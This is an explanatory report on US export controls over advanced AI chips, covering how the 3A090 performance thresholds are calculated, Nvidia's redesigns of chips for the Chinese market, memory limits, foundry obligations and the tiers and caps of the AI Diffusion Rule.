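# Export controls and allied technology sharing for AI and other critical technologies

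## What export controls are and how they came to cover AI

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or people without permission. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons. The controls that now shape the artificial intelligence (AI) industry cover dual-use items, which are products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. For example, the same chip can train a chatbot or simulate a nuclear explosion. The European Union, Japan and China have their own systems, but the United States has the most developed one, and most export control terms come from it.

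The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the dual-use controls through its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites ECRA as the agency's authority to list items, demand licences and skip the public notice and comment that most US regulations go through first. A control can therefore bind companies on the day BIS publishes it, before the public has commented on its wording.

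### One shipment, four questions

Take a US company with an order for servers built around the H200, a chip for AI work from the American designer Nvidia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the company's duties depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. (There is a fifth heading for conduct on the side, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.)

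The company starts with the Commerce Control List, a long catalogue whose entries each have a technical description and an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An H200 on its own falls under ECCN 3A090, and a server containing it under 4A090. The first digit marks the broad category, such as 3 for electronics and 4 for computers. The letter marks the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software and E for technology, which in this law means know-how. Companies classify their own goods, and a company that gets the code wrong still breaks the law if it ships without a required licence. Anything within the EAR that matches no entry, as the office chairs for the same data centre would, goes into EAR99, which the Bureau of Industry and Security calls a "basket" category.

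The exporter next checks the destination. For most of the list, this means consulting the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control, in which an X means that the export needs a licence. For advanced chips, the regulations name the destinations directly. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rules since 19 November 2026. H200 servers need no licence on the basis of destination if they are bound for Germany, but they need one for China. They now also need one for Malaysia, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale.

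A licence is the government's permission for a specific transaction. To sell the servers to a company in Shanghai, the exporter files an application, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. A licence exception is a standing permission that lets the exporter skip the application if the deal meets its terms. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, describes one that applies to chips, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. It covers chips going to a private company for development, production or storage, provided that neither the company nor its parent is in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An exporter could use it to ship chips to a factory that assembles servers.

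Selling advanced chips to a German buyer requires a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is in Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since 17 November 2023, sales of these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country have needed a licence, wherever the company is located.

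The buyer may also be on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses these licences. In February 2015, BIS added four Chinese organisations to the list over their involvement with supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear explosive activities. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022), the rule that first put AI chips on the control list, describes this case. Other lists cover buyers BIS cannot verify, military end users and people who have lost their export privileges.

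Finally, a licence requirement can depend on how goods will be used and by whom. An exporter who knows that its goods will help to build a missile in a country of concern may need a licence whatever the goods are. Restrictions on end uses and end users can apply to anything subject to the EAR, in principle even office chairs. But a restriction based on use depends on what the exporter knows. In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry, "military-civil fusion", made it harder to tell which goods were for restricted uses, and that this weakened the existing controls. The bureau therefore required licences for whole classes of chips and machines going to China, whether or not anyone could identify a military buyer. The drawback is that this requirement also covers sales with no military connection.

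An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a company shows controlled source code to an Iranian engineer in its California office, US law treats the disclosure as an export to Iran, known as a deemed export. This rule matters a good deal in an industry whose research staff come from many countries, and in 2022 BIS left deemed exports out of its new licence requirement for advanced chips.

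BIS can also impose a new licence requirement without publishing a rule, by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular transaction needs a licence. A company that ignores the letter violates the EAR and risks administrative or criminal penalties (Arnold &amp; Porter, *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks*, 2024). BIS also sends less forceful letters, such as "red flag" letters, which prompt a company to check a customer more closely.

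Direct notice can be expensive for the company that receives it. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that on 9 April 2025 the government had told it that the H20, a chip it was selling in China, now needed a licence. Five days later officials told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia faced a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

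### Where few firms can make the goods

A ban on selling a product works badly when many companies in many countries sell it. Advanced AI chips are easier to control because making one depends on at least four kinds of product, each with very few suppliers.

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, with another American company, AMD, some way behind. Foundries, which are factories that make chips to other firms' designs, use lithography to print the circuit patterns with light. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. TSMC of Taiwan is the leading foundry, and only Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States compete near the same level. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Nearly all of the best memory of this kind comes from SK Hynix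 and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory is important enough that BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China limits a chip's memory bandwidth as well as its computing power.

Because of this concentration, a government can achieve a lot by restricting a handful of companies, and a buyer they turn away cannot quickly find or build a substitute. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) connects this to work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on states at the hubs of economic networks. Such a state can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Export licensing gives a government some of both powers, because it can block a sale and applicants have to reveal who is buying and for what.

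The four points also depend on one another. A ban on chips alone would leave China free to buy chipmaking equipment and make its own chips, and BIS said in 2022 that Chinese production of advanced chips would be contrary to US interests. The 2022 rule therefore covered both chips and the equipment.

The lithography company, however, is Dutch, the leading foundry is Taiwanese and most of the memory is Korean. American law can apply to some of these foreign products because they contain American technology or are made with it, but the United States does not own the chokepoints outright, and much of the diplomacy over controls follows from that.

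### Four aims, four tests

Officials justify export controls in several ways at once, citing four recurring aims. These aims are easy to confuse, but evidence that is decisive for one may be nearly irrelevant to another.

The oldest aim of export controls is to deny military use. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to monitor its own citizens. Controls serve this aim if they keep weapons laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services from getting the computing power they want. Total chip sales to China are a poor measure of this, because a military programme may need only a small fraction of the computing power that a leading AI company needs.

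Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that militaries already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and that widely available commercial models can serve these uses. If so, a rival's military may have most of what it needs even without the largest models. They also dismiss computing power as a guide to what a model can do. Their point about existing uses does not depend on that claim, and a military may want the strongest models as well.

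Slowing a rival is a broader aim, because it also covers civilian companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 2026, is meant to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.) Judging whether the controls have succeeded would require knowing how far Chinese AI would have come without them, which nobody can observe. The controls may have slowed China even if it produces an impressive model, and a Chinese chip shortage is not proof of success if it also pushed Beijing to build a stronger domestic industry.

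Keeping a lead is a different aim from slowing China down, because a country can also widen its lead by advancing faster itself. The January 2026 rule, which opened the door to H200 sales in China, cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Among its conditions, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers for use in the United States, and the exports may not delay American orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release on the November rule, also states a commitment to "the global adoption of American technology". A sale to China that earns money for American research might therefore help maintain the lead while failing to slow China down. Much of the dispute over chip sales is about which of these two aims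 should count.

Leverage is the use of access as a bargaining tool. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US control system. Leverage should be judged by how other governments change their behaviour, including what they do to escape the pressure. Woodward and Rogoyski cite satellite navigation as a warning. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. In response, China built BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS, but America's European allies also funded their own system, Galileo. The three projects cost tens of billions of dollars in total. Leverage also requires a willingness to relax the control when the other side gives way, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that officials defend as essential to security.

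### From CoCom to the November 2026 rule

Western governments began coordinating their export controls at the start of the Cold War. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members, which eventually included Japan, Australia and most of NATO, agreed common lists of goods without a treaty, and any member could block another's request to sell a listed item to the East. Khlaaf and colleagues note that US controls on high-performance computing targeted the Soviet Union in the 1970s. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group that included Russia from the start, replaced it in 1996.

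The 1990s also brought a defeat that people still cite. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 Washington had largely dismantled the restrictions. The usual lesson, as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, is that export controls struggle against software that anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips are heavy, scarce and hard to copy, so they made a more promising place to begin with AI. The main steps since then are these:

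| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS adds advanced AI chips to the control list and restricts chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | BIS revises the chip rules and extends them to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the world into three tiers and adds the first control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model |
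| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider licences for H200-class chips for China case by case |
| June 2026 | BIS sends the AI developer Anthropic an is-informed letter about its most advanced models |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips, adds five countries to the licence requirement, tightens the rules for foundries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

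Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, advancing "in fits and starts". The AI Diffusion Rule is an odd example. It stayed in the regulations for a year and a half while the agency that wrote it declined to enforce it, and companies could not be sure which of its provisions still applied.

Its abandonment still left BIS able to control AI models under ECRA and the EAR, which BIS relied on for its letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026. The letter required a licence to provide two of the company's models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

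## How the rules decide which chips are controlled

The regulations use an arithmetic test to decide which chips are controlled. Any chip that meets it needs a licence for the listed destinations, regardless of who designed it, whereas BIS's letter to Anthropic applied to two named models. Exporters can do the calculation from a data sheet, and designers can do it before the chip exists. Nvidia has several times built products that fall just outside the limits.

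### The sum

AI work consists largely of one operation repeated in vast numbers: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The main measure in ECCN 3A090, total processing performance (TPP), counts how much of this a chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole entry, gives the formula:

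TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

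The bit length is in the formula because chips handle shorter numbers faster. In the regulation's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest TPP counts. Manufacturers also advertise speeds for "sparse" data, in which many of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. These speeds can be double the normal ones, but the regulation disregards them.

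The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. With a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could order several smaller chips, each under the limit, and wire them together. If Nvidia cut its A100, which has a TPP of 4,992, into three equal parts, each part would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density, so a density limit would still apply to it. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by attaching cheap older silicon.

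A chip falls under ECCN 3A090 if it fits any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

These limits come from the text of February 2025. The changes that BIS announced in November 2026 concern destinations, data centres and foundries.

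Paragraph .a covers the strongest chips, and paragraph .b covers a middle band. Exporters of data-centre chips in the middle band may be able to use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. For China, this means telling BIS before shipping and waiting to see whether it objects. Neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker does not design or market it for data centres. This exempts most gaming hardware, but it also makes a chip's status depend partly on how its maker markets it.

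### Three Nvidia chips

Nvidia's published specifications are enough to run the test on the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022) and the H20, which Nvidia made for China after the rules changed in 2023.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
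| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | outside both paragraphs |

The A100 exceeds the 4,800 limit by 4%, and its density is only slightly above 5.92. The H100 has more than three times the TPP that paragraph .a requires. (The same unit also measures whole data centres: the limit of 12,000,000 TPP in the November 2026 rule on remote access equals about 760 H100s.)

The H20's TPP is 32 points (1.3%) below 2,400, and its density is 9% below 3.2. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the chip has 78 active clusters of processing cores, out of 144 on the full design. With two more clusters running at the same speed, its TPP would have been 2,429 and the H20 would have fallen under paragraph .b.

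The H20 has the same die as the H100, with much of it switched off or slowed down. The idle silicon still counts as die area, which keeps the density low. A chip with the same TPP on half the area would have a density of 5.8 and would fall under paragraph .b. A company can therefore lower a chip's density by using a large, expensive die for a slow product, which Nvidia evidently thought was worthwhile for the Chinese market.

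### Rule and redesign

The original limits of October 2022 used interconnect speed as the second condition instead. A chip needed a licence only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rules limited interconnect speed because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. These chips constantly pass results to one another, and if the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

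The A100's links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut them to 400, left the chip's AI computing power unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It did much the same to the H100, whose links ran at 900, and called that version the H800. The entry covered only chips that met both the link-speed and computing-power conditions, so slower links were enough to take a chip of any computing power out of it.

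The H800's slower links turned out to be a weak handicap. Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2023 Chinese organisations were clearly training models on the chip without significant problems. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s and wrote software that made up for the slower links. A capable team could work around the interconnect limit, though doing so took engineering time.

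In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old test with the present paragraphs .a and .b, dropping the interconnect condition and introducing performance density. It also added ".z" paragraphs to nine other ECCNs, so that a product listed elsewhere, for example as encryption equipment, is still controlled if it contains such a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* lists the products that Nvidia could no longer sell to Chinese buyers without a licence: the A100 and H100, the A800 and H800 made to comply with the previous rule, two other data-centre chips, and the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

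Within weeks Nvidia had samples of three replacements, the H20, L20 and L2. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, described them as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density. The L20 has a density of 3.14, just below the 3.2 that would have put it in paragraph .b, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, just below the lowest limit of 1,600.

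Nvidia was selective about what it removed to make the H20. The chip has 85% less TPP than the H100 but only 41% fewer active core clusters. Nvidia restored the link speed to 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's, because BIS no longer measured link speed. The H20 also has more and faster memory than the original H100.

For about a year and a half, the H20 was the strongest AI chip that Nvidia could sell in China without a licence. In April 2025, a BIS notice imposed a licence requirement on the H20 without changing the published limits. According to Nvidia's disclosure, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, neither of which is included in the 3A090 limits. Nvidia was soon working on another version of the chip with "drastically reduced" memory capacity, according to a report relayed in TweakTown's *NVIDIA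 rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China*.

An individual notice closes the gap faster than a new formula does, and a designer cannot plan around it. But companies that have fully complied with the published rule, as Nvidia had, also face that uncertainty.

### Why memory matters

TPP measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic. During inference, when a company runs a trained model, memory often limits the chip more than arithmetic speed does. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token.

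To generate each token, a chip running a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, must read 70 gigabytes. Wccftech gives the H20's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data, as 4.0 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens per second for a single user. The H100, at 3.35 terabytes per second, can generate at most 48. The H20 is about 20% faster here despite its reduced computing power, in line with the advantage that SemiAnalysis reported before it went on sale. At this speed the H20 uses less than 3% of its 8-bit computing power, so most of the computing power that Nvidia removed would have been idle anyway.

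The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can then read the weights once for everyone's next token, but it still has to do separate arithmetic for each user. In this simple example, computing power becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. Long conversations make memory more of a limit, because the chip also has to read stored data about each one. The 20% figure is best taken as applying to work limited by memory, which is a large part of inference but not all of it.

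The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, used the same figure in *The H20 Problem* to argue that BIS should block the H20 and extend the limits to inference chips. IFP also argued that inference has become part of training. Developers increasingly improve a model by having it generate many attempts and learn from the good ones, and a chip that generates text quickly helps with that too.

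TPP also does not distinguish between chips that differ only in memory. According to IFP, the H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but six stacks of more advanced high-bandwidth memory instead of five. The two chips have the same TPP, but the H200 is clearly better at inference. The January 2026 licensing policy partly fills this gap with a memory bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

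High-bandwidth memory has had its own entry, 3A090.c, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The entry covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the package or stack. It excludes memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing, so it did not affect the H20.

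Paragraph .c restricts the supply of memory stacks sold separately from processors. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can design its own processor, as Huawei has done, but it still needs fast memory. Without paragraph .c, it could have ordered that memory from South Korea. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the older HBM2 standard generally seems to remain available, while newer versions are generally restricted. Chinese manufacturers already make HBM2 and had announced plans to ship its successor, HBM3, by 2026. This part of the control may therefore stop being effective sooner than the limits on processors.

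### What a foundry can tell from a design

Applying the arithmetic test requires knowing what the chip can do. The designer knows, but the foundry that makes the chip may have only the customer's word, and the customer can lie. Since January 2025, the regulations have therefore required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor falls under 3A090.a. This presumption applies to chips made with "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced processes, including many ordinary products.

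A foundry can overcome the presumption by getting the TPP and density figures from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. It can also do so if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors and the foundry or an approved company packages it outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. The foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into each square millimetre. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

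Counting transistors is a cruder test than total processing performance (TPP), since transistors can do many things besides AI arithmetic, but it is harder to cheat. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers until 31 December to apply for approval. Its November rule then left fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a chip is controlled when the designer is in a country that needs a licence.

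For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises on a schedule, to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The TPP and density limits stay the same until BIS changes them.

### Fixed limits and sliding limits

A fixed limit becomes stricter, relative to the best chips, every time those chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the rate of improvement across 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Computing speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took 3.41 years to double. Memory bandwidth is therefore becoming more of a bottleneck, so a test based on arithmetic alone leaves out more of what makes a chip useful.

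The research group Epoch AI got a lower figure, 36% a year, using a more varied set of 170 devices and grouping their processing units differently. The difference affects how quickly a limit becomes outdated. Over three years, the ratio of the best chip to a fixed limit grows by a factor of 4.3 at the higher rate and 2.5 at the lower one.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also worked out the gap that the limits create. They compared the TPP of Nvidia's strongest chip in 2025, the B300, with that of the strongest chip the company could export under each set of rules:

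| Rules | Strongest exportable chip | B300's advantage in TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 limits | H800 | 3.54 times |
| 2025 limits | H20 | 23.6 times |
| 2025 limits, with H200 sales approved | H200 | 3.54 times |

Approving the H200 therefore returns the gap to what it would have been under the 2022 rules. The match is unsurprising because the H800 and the H200 have the same processor design.

These ratios overstate the practical difference. They compare theoretical peaks, and TPP counts the B300's speed on 4-bit numbers, which not every task can use. They also assume that the controls work perfectly and that no other country supplies a comparable chip. The B300 is also expensive. Its advantage per dollar was 5.16 times over the H20 and is 2.57 times over the H200. Buyers can make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them, so the per-dollar figures are probably the better guide to what a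 determined and well-funded buyer loses.

A fixed limit will in time catch ordinary products. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, was already over 4,800 when Nvidia released it in 2022. Governments had the same problem with general-purpose computers. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to replace their formula for computer performance, which counted millions of operations per second, with one that counted trillions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted the new formula and set new control levels. Ansari describes a similar weakness in the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The computing power used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, and the Act allows officials to update the figure but gives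 no formula for doing so.

A fixed limit also becomes less effective once the buyer's country can make better chips than the limit allows it to import. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate Huawei's Ascend 910C only slightly below Nvidia's H200 in computing power and memory. If they are right, the 3A090 limits no longer determine the best chip that a Chinese company can get. The limits still affect how many good chips it can get, because Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

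The alternative is a sliding limit, which rises with the frontier and keeps the buyer, say, one generation behind. American companies keep their customers, and Chinese buyers have less reason to switch to Huawei. However, the buyer gets more powerful chips each time the limit rises. This matters little to a government that only wants to stay ahead, but it is a serious problem for one worried about a particular capability, such as weapons design, because a chip that is good enough for that purpose remains good enough when a better one comes out.

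The dispute over the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's latest generation proposed for China, exposed a further difficulty. The chip has half the performance of the B300 at roughly half the price, so a company that can buy twice as many loses little. For the same total computing power and memory bandwidth, a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than one built from B300s. IFP calculated that the B30A would also exceed the export limits by more than 18 times, but it appears to divide by 1,600, the lowest TPP in the entry. Against 4,800, the factor would be about six.

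Quantity therefore matters as much as where the limit is set, and a test applied to one chip at a time cannot control quantity. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, by the think tank IFP, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, the advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Both scenarios are extreme, because smuggling does happen and the policy that BIS adopted in January 2026 caps the number of chips. The ranges are also wide partly because of uncertainty about Chinese demand and about how widely developers will use 4-bit arithmetic.

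IFP opposes a sliding limit because it forecasts that Huawei will be unable to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing domestic ones. It also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese manufacturers whatever Washington does. If both predictions hold, raising the limit would give China more computing power and do little to hold back its chip industry. The argument would be weaker if Chinese production grew faster than IFP expects.

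In practice the United States has mixed the two approaches. The 4,800 limit has stood since 2022, but the January 2026 policy gives chips with a TPP below 21,000 a better chance of a licence for China. The 21,000 threshold is just above the TPP of AMD's MI325X (about 20,900), a chip the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names as an example. BIS set this threshold to fit chips already on sale, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to fit the rule. The policy has no formula for the next increase, so officials will have to decide again when better chips arrive.

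## Licences, quotas and country tiers

Licences make permission to buy chips conditional, because a chip's technical specifications do not show whether the buyer will resell it, rent it to a foreign army or leave it in an unguarded building. The government decides who may apply, buyers accept conditions, someone checks that they comply, and buyers that break their promises can lose their supply. Since 2025 the United States has tried this approach with quotas for most of the world, negotiated deals in the Gulf and sales to China.

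### The AI Diffusion Rule

The quotas came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export 3A090.a chips to any destination. BIS then eased the requirement for countries it trusted. It started with a worldwide requirement because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and it wanted to see where large shipments were going.

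Lawyers soon called the resulting groups Tiers 1, 2 and 3:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies | No licence for companies based in the group, if they certify how they will use the chips |
| 2 | Everyone else, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates | BIS normally approves licences up to a national cap, then refuses them |
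| 3 | Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran | BIS normally refuses licences |

Eight of the 18 allies were outside the European Union: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom and Norway. The other ten were the EU members France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The remaining 17 EU members were in Tier 2, which divided the EU's single market between two tiers. BIS said it chose the 18 because their governments worked to prevent diversion and their companies would use AI to advance interests shared with the United States.

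The Tier 1 exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify. A company that did qualify had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1. It also could not rent those companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the rule's separate control on model weights.

### The caps in H100s

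BIS wrote the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which means little to most readers. Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives the number of H100s that would use up each allowance. For a Tier 2 country, the cap works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same figure, roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The other allowances convert as follows:

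| Allowance | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One Tier 2 country, total to the end of 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The same country, after its government gives security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
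| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Most of these results are so close to round numbers that BIS probably started with a number of H100s and converted it into TPP. The caps limit total computing power, so they allow fewer chips as chips become more powerful. A country that bought only B300s, Nvidia's strongest chip of 2025, would have reached its cap with about 14,100 of them.

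ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* highlighted that every Tier 2 country had the same cap. At the cap, India would have had one H100 for every 29,000 people and Iceland one for every eight. A uniform cap makes some sense as a way to prevent a single cluster large enough to train a leading model, because such a cluster is equally dangerous in a small country, but much less as a way to share out a technology that hospitals, banks and universities use.

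BIS planned to track and publish each country's running total. Applicants had to attach a purchase order or a firm contract, and licences generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. Both rules would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's quota without using it.

### What approved operators had to promise

An approved operator could get far more chips than an ordinary applicant, and the Bureau of Industry and Security hoped the caps would push data-centre companies to apply for this status. The status had two versions. A company based in a Tier 1 country could apply for a universal authorisation, which allowed it to build in any country outside Tier 3. Any company based outside Tier 3 could apply for a national authorisation, which came with the limits in the table for each country where the company operated. These chips did not count towards the country's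 own cap.

Universal operators could place at most 25% of their computing power outside Tier 1, and at most 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed up to 70,000 in India.

For national operators, BIS instead estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, then set the limits about 12 months behind that. These limits were to rise every quarter, unlike those in the rules for individual chips, but BIS fixed the schedule only to the end of 2027.

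In return, operators accepted many conditions. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest common security standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to screen staff for past work with the Chinese government or military, plan the security of each shipment and report stolen chips within 30 days.

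Twice a year, operators also had to give BIS a count of their chips at each facility, including those lost, broken or resold. They had to keep records for five years and give BIS access to the records and the buildings. An operator that broke the terms could lose its status in one country or worldwide, along with its chip allocations and export licences. It might also face penalties under US law.

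An operator that had spent heavily on security could still lose its status and its chips through no fault of its own, because national authorisation depended on an arrangement between the host government and the US government. If either government withdrew, BIS could revoke the authorisation.

### Why the rule was never enforced

Chip and cloud companies criticised the rule as soon as it appeared. Nvidia argued that it would restrict technology already common in gaming computers and would weaken American companies without making the country safer. Microsoft accepted the security conditions but wanted BIS to drop the numerical caps, arguing that they would make customers in Tier 2 countries doubt their future supply and turn to Chinese companies.

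Allies objected to their tier as much as to the caps. The European Commission replied on the day of publication that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland had a particular grievance because it was a NATO member hosting American troops, yet had the same cap as countries with no US alliance.

Defenders answered that few Tier 2 countries were close to 50,000 advanced chips, and that a university or hospital could buy up to 1,700 a year without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that the rule put no new restrictions on using American models over the internet. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and wanted parts of it tightened, including by lowering the limit on licence-free purchases, because smugglers might exploit them. It also proposed letting Tier 2 countries with good security buy more.

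The companies' warning about Chinese substitutes was weak in the short run, because Huawei could not make enough chips for China, let alone for export. The complaint about trust was stronger, because a government planning a national data centre needs to know that it can expand and replace its chips for a decade or more, and BIS had set the country caps only to the end of 2027. Microsoft's proposal would have kept the rule's main protection against theft and diversion but removed the limit on how much computing power could accumulate abroad, which was BIS's other purpose.

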